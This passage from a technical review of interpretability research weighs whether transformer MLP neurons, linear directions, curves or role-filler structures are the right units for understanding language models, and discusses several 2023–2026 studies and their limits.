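to the residual stream. Most of the studies below treat the number in front of d as the neuron's activation. *Interventional Training* records only σ(g · h), so two papers about "the same neuron" may be measuring different numbers.

The vector d is the same for every input, and a neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

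Gating also makes it harder to say when a neuron is "on". Suppose g · h = 2 and u · h = 3. Then the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3, and changing the sign of u · h makes it −5.3. If g · h = −2 instead, the first factor is −0.24, and the activation is about −0.7 when u · h = 3 and 0.7 when u · h = −3. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive factors or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, reports that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

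### How neurons fell out of favour

Early studies of vision networks found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts. The best-known exception is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, it activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and nobody had found anything these have in common that would explain it.

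The original example of superposition also came from InceptionV1. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues found a car detector whose output went to neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Neurons looked even less interpretable in the first large surveys of language models. Cammarata recalls two in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 and predict the neuron's activations from that description. About 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable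 by the project's most generous measure.

More recently, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with the principal components of its activations. The neurons were again the worse units, because their explanations were less complete and harder to understand.

A low score in such a survey can mean that the neuron is a bad unit or that its description is bad. In 2023, GPT-4 worked from a few text excerpts and could not run experiments. The OpenAI figure is therefore better evidence of how many neurons that method could explain than of how many have an explanation.

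### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and so has a commercial interest in models being understandable. The essay is presented as an informal working hypothesis. Its main claim is that the field misinterpreted its best examples, including the ones Cammarata helped find.

If the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination. Cammarata reports that none does, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is a good test because a stored "car" combination that no later neuron reads has the same problem as D1 in the recoded XNOR circuit, which carried information that nothing downstream used.

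Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as a single car neuron covering many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things in one neuron when they run short of neurons, since the small versions should then have had the most mixed neurons.

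This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons must produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in image classifiers of this type. It is weaker evidence about networks that already exist. When Cammarata retrains the original architecture, its deep layers are still messy, though Cammarata interprets the least legible neurons there as having expanded into neighbouring concepts.

An older result fits the essay poorly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had found among the neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata attributes the mess in InceptionV1 to its later layers having overflowed, which would not explain why curve detectors were missing from the neurons in the early layers.

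### What counts as one job

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron *poles* do mainly one job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative can count as two poles with one main job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those would still have two jobs in all.

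The count of neurons with one job depends on several other choices, most of which Cammarata describes in a footnote. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but its weak activations include stories about other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how many of these weaker activations a researcher examines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool didn't detect this because it used only the preceding text. The count also depends on how researchers treat closely related idioms in two languages.

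Cammarata says the exact number matters less than why things share a neuron, and explains most of the remaining mixtures by *recursive generalization*. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

The history explains how this neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but it does not make them one variable. The neuron adds the same vector d for both, so a later layer can treat them differently only by using information from other neurons. If the layer treats them alike, they are one variable for that layer, whatever their history. The number of variables the neuron represents therefore depends on how later layers use its output, which a list of the texts that activate it does not show.

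Arithmetic provides a cleaner case. A network can compute the product of x and y from two squares, since

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

A neuron that helps compute (x + y)² will respond when x is large and also when y is large. A researcher who tested x and y separately would find two seemingly unrelated triggers, even though the neuron only tracks x + y. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic without any superposition, because the researcher is testing for the wrong concepts.

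Counting neurons' functions also requires a rule that other people can apply. The figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress in understanding neurons.

### Three tests on a larger model

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defines its terms more carefully. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Another expert, called the shared expert, processes every token.

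To test how many neurons matter at once, they first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

They then looked for each neuron's jobs by studying its connections rather than the topics of the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it on various inputs and how later ones use its output, then grouped inputs that it handles in the same way into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with nearly all the causal effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. This definition of a job is better than Cammarata's because it groups texts that the network processes alike, even if they look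 unrelated to a person.

Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model then used the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, where the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It estimated the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these estimates into the network in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
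- **Synthesis.** It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest of these. If a neuron responds to ships, a description that mentions ships will easily separate the passages that activate it from random ones, because most random passages contain no ships. The hard cases are passages about ships that don't activate the neuron. Simulation is more demanding because the estimates have to work inside the network, and synthesis requires the description to hold for text outside the corpus. All three mainly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues note that descriptions become less precise as a neuron fires more weakly. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

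However, a capable agent might find a neat explanation for almost any quantity. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The paper therefore includes random-direction baselines, in which the researcher takes a random weighted sum of neurons and analyses it just like a single neuron. If random sums had as few modes as single neurons, the result would reflect the clustering method or the text rather than the neuron basis.

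Comparing neurons with random directions in a trained network shows whether the choice of coordinates matters, whereas the random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* show what a method finds without any training. Neither comparison can show that neurons are the best coordinates, because a deliberately chosen direction might do better than a neuron or a random direction.

### What the weak activations do

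The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied to the 92.2% figure in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointing out that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but also kept every neuron in the shared expert. When the shared expert is counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, the share the model needs falls to 12%.

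inneratom-ai then took the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. Seventeen of them were dense models, which have no experts and run every neuron on every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs goes up.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
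|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Describing each of 286,000 neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words for a single token. Researchers rarely want to explain everything about a token, and a particular behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons, such as the 18 for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b. Still, a falling percentage does not mean a larger model is simpler to explain.

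In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

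The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over all tokens, so the model could still do much worse on a few of them. Suppose a model's loss is 2 units per token, measured with natural logarithms, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058 units per token. If the whole rise fell on one token in fifty, perhaps those where the model does something difficult, the loss on those tokens would go up by 2.9 units, and the model would give the correct token about one eighteenth of its former probability.

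*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes a similar argument about ablation in general. Destroying 95% of a model's circuits may change GPT-2's output a great deal but not GPT-4's, since GPT-4's remaining 5% could be enough to get most common predictions roughly right. By this argument, a small rise in loss becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

Tigges and colleagues looked beyond the loss and discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which have two negative factors. These tend to be small (0.7 against 5.3 in the example), so a rule that keeps the strongest activations will tend to discard them. Weak activations may therefore matter for some abilities even when they hardly affect average prediction.

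### Judging neurons by what they write

Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons concerns inputs, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it provides support from outside Goodfire, though for a somewhat different claim.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that becomes active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", although an automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention that name. Its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector d to the residual stream, and a researcher who looked only at d would get the sign of its effect wrong.

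Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here record how small changes at one layer affect later computation. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which researchers use to translate a vector into the words it promotes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average, and propose an improved version.

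With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Earlier work had suggested instead that each layer uses its own coordinates, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers.

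The 1% figure is compatible with a great deal of polysemanticity in the older sense. The John neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects but still counts as writing one concept. That seems right if the neuron's function is to help produce the next word. It would be less satisfactory if a later layer's computation depended on whether the text was about software or the Bible, because this neuron's output doesn't distinguish them. The J-lens's output also consists of words, so a quantity without a convenient word may be hard to recognise there.

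Shone and Dunlap's second post tests whether such readings are useful. Neurons selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. These results support causal use and make neurons a sensible starting point when there is no labelled data. They do not show whether a neuron is a single variable, because a vector that steers a model well can still be only part of a larger quantity.

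### Unfamiliar text

A description of a neuron is based on the texts used to examine it. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which explanations of the same neurons changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this as the main question about both Goodfire publications, because people want interpretability most for behaviour that nobody has seen before. The post proposes checking whether any given explanation helps people predict what the model will do better than they could by just reading the prompt.

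The post also suggests trying the descriptions on text such as random gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and sequences with an invented rule that the model has to learn from the prompt. The invented rule is perhaps the most informative test. Suppose a neuron is described as "names of ships", and the prompt defines a new code in which ship names stand for numbers. The description may still predict when the neuron fires, but not what its output now contributes to the answer. The "factual" direction in Gemma changed its meaning after a conversation about opposite day, and there is no obvious reason why the same could not happen to neurons.

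### From neurons to behaviour

Even perfect descriptions of the neurons would cover only the MLP blocks, because attention heads have no neurons. In "The secretaries near the cars", a neuron at "cars" can respond to the subject being plural only after an attention head has moved that information there. The ablations in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* removed MLP activations and left attention intact, so they do not show how much attention contributed.

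Many behaviours also involve more neurons than anyone can think about at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which makes the mechanism readable in a sense. But a list of related concepts doesn't explain how the model combines them into an answer, and the combination may have a simpler description than its parts. The absolute-value network, for example, can be described as computing "the size of x", which is shorter than a description of its two neurons.

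The neuron basis also leaves out some concepts that other methods find. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP block. Many of a transcoder's learned units were copies of individual neurons, which strongly supports using neurons because transcoders were designed to replace them. The most active neurons also explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the learned units. The other learned units were unstable across training runs, but they represented many additional interpretable concepts.

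Neurons may be good units for the MLP blocks and poor ones for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, predicts roughly this for well-trained models near full capacity, because overlapping features interfere with each other and having them everywhere would produce too much noise. The burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's parameters into components. The method found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

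The need for compression is greater in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and they add their outputs to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors therefore cannot all be orthogonal, and every later layer receives only the sum.

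## Directions and subspaces as units

The residual stream sums the outputs of many blocks, so a useful unit there has to be recoverable from that sum. The usual candidate is a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, but the phrase covers several claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing any of these claims.

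### Reading, writing and adding

Let h be an activation vector. A network lets researchers *read* a concept along a direction r if the projection r · h indicates how strongly the concept is present. They can *write* the concept along a direction v if replacing h with h + cv changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone. Concepts *add* if the whole activation has the form

h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + ...

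where b is constant, xᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ is its direction.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish reading a concept from a model's activations, writing a concept into them, and the older observation that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in word vectors. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each concept lies along a single line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of only a few concepts, which can be true even if some concepts don't lie along a single line.

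Elhage and colleagues point out that only the last step, from the strengths xᵢ to the activation, has to be linear. The concept itself can be a complicated function of the text. For example, a model may need many layers to work out whether a sentence is sarcastic.

### Getting a direction from labelled examples

The simplest method is the difference of means. For grammatical number, a researcher averages the activations for plural subjects and subtracts the average for singular ones:

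v = mean(h, plural) − mean(h, singular)

If concepts add, v equals the direction for number times the average change in number, plus the same product for every other concept. The other terms vanish only if the two groups are balanced on those concepts. If the plural sentences are also more formal, v will include some of the formality direction. Using matched pairs that differ only in number avoids this.

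Park and colleagues used pairs of words to find directions for 27 concepts in the open 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2. They worked with the model's output vectors, one for each word in its vocabulary. The model scores a word by taking the dot product of its vector with the final activation. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the left-out pair's vectors pointed the same way. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

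### Why a good reading direction can be a bad steering vector

Suppose "plural" has the direction v₁ = (1, 0) and "past tense" has the direction v₂ = (1, 1). Then

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ = (x₁ + x₂, x₂)

Projecting h onto v₁ gives x₁ + x₂, which mixes number with tense. Taking the dot product with r = (1, −1) measures number correctly, since r · h = x₁. But adding r to the activation is a poor way to make the sentence plural, because r = 2v₁ − v₂, so adding it raises "plural" by 2 and lowers "past tense" by 1. To change number alone, the researcher has to add v₁. The directions for measuring and changing number coincide only if v₁ is orthogonal to the other concepts' directions.

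Steering vectors and reading vectors also respond differently to a change of coordinates, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) emphasise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, then a steering vector v becomes Av, but a reading vector r must become A⁻ᵀr (the inverse transpose of A times r) to keep its readout the same. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns v₁ into (2, 0) but r into (0.5, −1). Both are stored as lists of the same length, and researchers often use one as the other.

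Yao and colleagues also discuss *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. The paper computed one difference-of-means vector and used it in two interventions. One added the vector to activations, where its length matters. The other removed the activations' component along the vector, where only the line it spans matters. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked but argue that "a single refusal direction" is a stronger conclusion than either result supports, because the two experiments test different mathematical objects. Still, two different interventions that both change refusal are decent evidence that the model uses the direction causally, though they leave open whether the direction is the whole variable.

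### Three features in two dimensions

If the directions have to be orthogonal, a space with d dimensions can hold only d of them. Superposition gets around this limit by tolerating some interference. The smallest interesting case puts three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

v₁ = (1, 0)

v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with the feature's vector and applying ReLU.

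| Active features | h | Three readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, ReLU removes all the interference and the answer is exact. With two, the network still identifies the right features but outputs half their true values. With three, the vectors cancel to zero.

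Whether the scheme pays depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise 0. The triangle makes a total squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). If p is 0.01, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times as large. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and for more common features, dropping one gives the lower error.

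Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements on its own. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Without the ReLU, the best network never stores more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the result depends on how rarely the features are active. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When the five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, it stored all of them, arranged in a regular pentagon.

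A larger version, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, produced opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this structure was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. They had also chosen the toy model's features themselves and made them sparse. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can arise from training, but not how much of it a language model has.

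### Storing features and computing with them

The triangle only stores features in superposition. A network *computes* in superposition if it applies more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The claim that a network computes in superposition is stronger than the claim that it stores features that way, and it is more relevant to the dispute over neurons, in which Cammarata doubts the original examples of superposition.

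*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a toy model that seemed to perform computation in superposition. The model has 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and it is trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. It did better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLU functions and ignores the rest. The paper already raised the possibility that this was not computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

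Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an unintended side effect of the set-up. The network carries its inputs in a residual stream through fixed random vectors that are not quite orthogonal, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for others. The neurons could reduce the error by dealing with this mixing. The gain grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when they removed the mixing.

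A month later, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a version of the model on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalises large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half the functions leads to a high loss. The trained network assigned each feature to a small set of neurons, and these sets overlapped. Networks with hand-designed sets of the same kind had only 1.1 to 1.2 times the trained network's loss, so this description captures most of what the network learned. However, this is still a toy model, and language models are trained on a different loss.

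In theory, a network could compute many more features than it has neurons. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, a network computing m features needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 4,000 neurons for a million features. This lower bound doesn't show that real networks come close to that minimum.

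### Which angles are real

The triangle works because of the angles between its vectors. Researchers also compare directions in real networks by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. But a cosine is a fact about the network's function only if it stays the same in every equivalent version of the network.

In a plain linear layer, the function the network computes does not determine the angle between two directions in its activations. Suppose one matrix produces h and the next matrix, W, multiplies it. A researcher can replace h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and W with WA⁻¹ without changing the output, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. But A can stretch and shear the space, so two orthogonal directions can end up at almost any angle.

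The residual stream is more constrained because most current transformers normalise it before each block reads it. A common method, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For example, h = (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54. Rotating h leaves this number unchanged, so the next matrix can undo the rotation. Doubling the first coordinate instead gives (6, 4), which has a root mean square of 5.10. Halving that coordinate after normalisation then gives (3, 4)/5.10, where the original network had (3, 4)/3.54. The discrepancy varies with h, so no fixed matrix can correct it. Apart from changes in overall scale, the next matrix can compensate only for rotations and reflections, which preserve cosines.

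Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that such rotations leave the network's output unchanged. They used this result to shrink models by rotating the residual stream so that some coordinates hardly varied, then deleting those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks.

Whether the rotation works depends on the architecture. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, which treats one direction differently from the others. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore moved that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices before rotating. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the rotation fails in models that normalise a block's output and rescale each of its coordinates before adding it to the stream.

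An attention head allows even more freedom in how its vectors are represented. It compares queries with keys by taking their dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the angles between keys. A common way of encoding word position reduces this freedom without removing it. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys with similar directions. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

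Researchers studying one set of parameters can fairly treat its angles as facts about that set. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that researchers should check that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions.

### The causal inner product

Only a linear map separates the last normalisation from the output scores, so any invertible change of coordinates is allowed there. If λ is the final activation and γ is a word's output vector, the word's score is λ · γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all scores the same. Training depends on the vectors only through these scores, so it gives no reason to prefer ordinary Euclidean angles.

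Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different way of measuring angles. Their principle is that concepts which can vary freely should be orthogonal. Gender and language are an example, since English and French together supply "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". To turn this into a formula, they assume that if someone picks a random word from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. This leads to the *causal inner product*

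⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) describes how the output vectors vary over the vocabulary. If A changes the coordinates, the covariance changes to match and the result is the same. The formula also turns a reading vector into a steering vector, by multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹. The derivation leaves some freedom, however, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for settling it, so they take the simplest option.

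In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concept directions were nearly orthogonal. Adding increasing amounts of the male-to-female steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. This barely changed the relative probability of "king" and "King", which differ only in capitalisation.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the orthogonality is close to automatic. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction and pushes most vectors towards right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly orthogonal. The post repeated the analysis that a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had applied to categories such as animals and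 mammals. Words for joy came out nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The analysis gave the same result for meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for random, untrained output vectors.

The objection seems right about orthogonality, and it reaches further than it first appears. Adding c times a steering vector s to λ changes the preference for "King" over "king" by

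c × s · (γ(King) − γ(king))

This is c times the causal inner product of the two differences, so the absence of a side effect on capitalisation is the orthogonality result in another form. The alignment of word pairs is better evidence, because random pairs did not show it. Park and colleagues also tested only the output, not the intermediate layers, which are followed by nonlinear steps that could respond differently.

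Ordinary cosine similarity may still be informative in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some variables need more than one direction. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle, with day k at

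(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and Monday at k = 0. Along the first coordinate, Monday has the value 1, while Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62. Other directions confuse other days or squeeze them together. Writing along a single direction fails too. The step from Monday to Wednesday and the step from Thursday to Saturday point in different directions, so no single vector means "two days later".

Engels and colleagues found circles like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering the latents of sparse autoencoders. To decide whether a two-dimensional feature is one unit, they ask whether any rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is *irreducible*. Real data rarely meets this definition exactly, so they measure how irreducible a feature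 is.

They then looked for a task that might use the circles, and tried prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the 144 month problems, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle by moving the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle. They replaced the rest of that activation with its average over the prompts, in case a backup copy of the day was stored there. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

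They also tested positions that the model would not normally produce, at many angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answers implied that it reads the day from the angle. This is a stronger test than swapping one day for another, because a lookup table of seven points would not predict the answers between and beyond them. Separately, "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was.

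The circle contradicts the claim that every concept has a single line. It is compatible with the claim that concepts add, since the circle lies in a plane whose contribution the network can add to those of other concepts. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and say their method may have missed others. Their definition of irreducibility is also purely statistical, so the network may not treat an irreducible feature as one variable.

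### Steering along a curve

A circle fits in a plane, but other variables follow curves that bend through many dimensions. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked it questions such as "What is four letters after m?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities.

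The candidate variable is position along the curve. Distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the output curve (0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages). Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, especially for ages (0.36).

The intervention moved between two points, such as Tuesday and Friday, either in a straight line, as in ordinary steering, or along the curve. On the circle above, each day is 1 from the centre, but the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from it, and no day has much support there. In the experiments, the straight route made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next.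 The table gives the total distance of the outputs from those the model produces naturally.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays (1 is a perfect fit). For ages, R² was only 0.47 against 0.24, so other routes through activation space can produce much the same outputs.

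*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found similar distortion when a language model's predictions had a bell-shaped distribution. Steering the mean from 300 to 500 in a straight line made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the fitted curve kept its shape.

These results show that a straight line between two averages can be the wrong intervention even when both endpoints are right. They are weaker evidence that the network uses the curve as a variable. Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains, so we should expect the activations to resemble the outputs to some extent. The method also requires the answers' labels in advance. Finally, a good fit is easier to get with curves than with lines because there are many more curves to choose from.

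### Roles and fillers

Addition ignores order, so if the representation of a sentence were just the sum of a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, from August 2026, tests an old proposal from cognitive science for distinguishing such sentences. The proposal treats each word as a *filler* and each position in the sentence as a *role*, and binds the two with a product of their vectors.

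For a small example that leaves out the verb, let the fillers be cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and let the roles be subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler f and a role r is a table whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. Adding the tables for the two nouns gives

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats chase dogs" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "Dogs chase cats" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

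where each cell is one column of the sentence's table. Multiplying the table by a role vector gives back the filler in that role. A linear map then turns the table into an ordinary activation vector, so the pattern may be invisible in the individual coordinates.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests the proposal on a network by training a second model, which can only build representations of this form, to imitate the network's activations. It then replaces the original activations with the imitations and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Small networks and seven language models largely did. The paper also edits representations directly. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's made the network behave as if it had read that the lawyer was clever.

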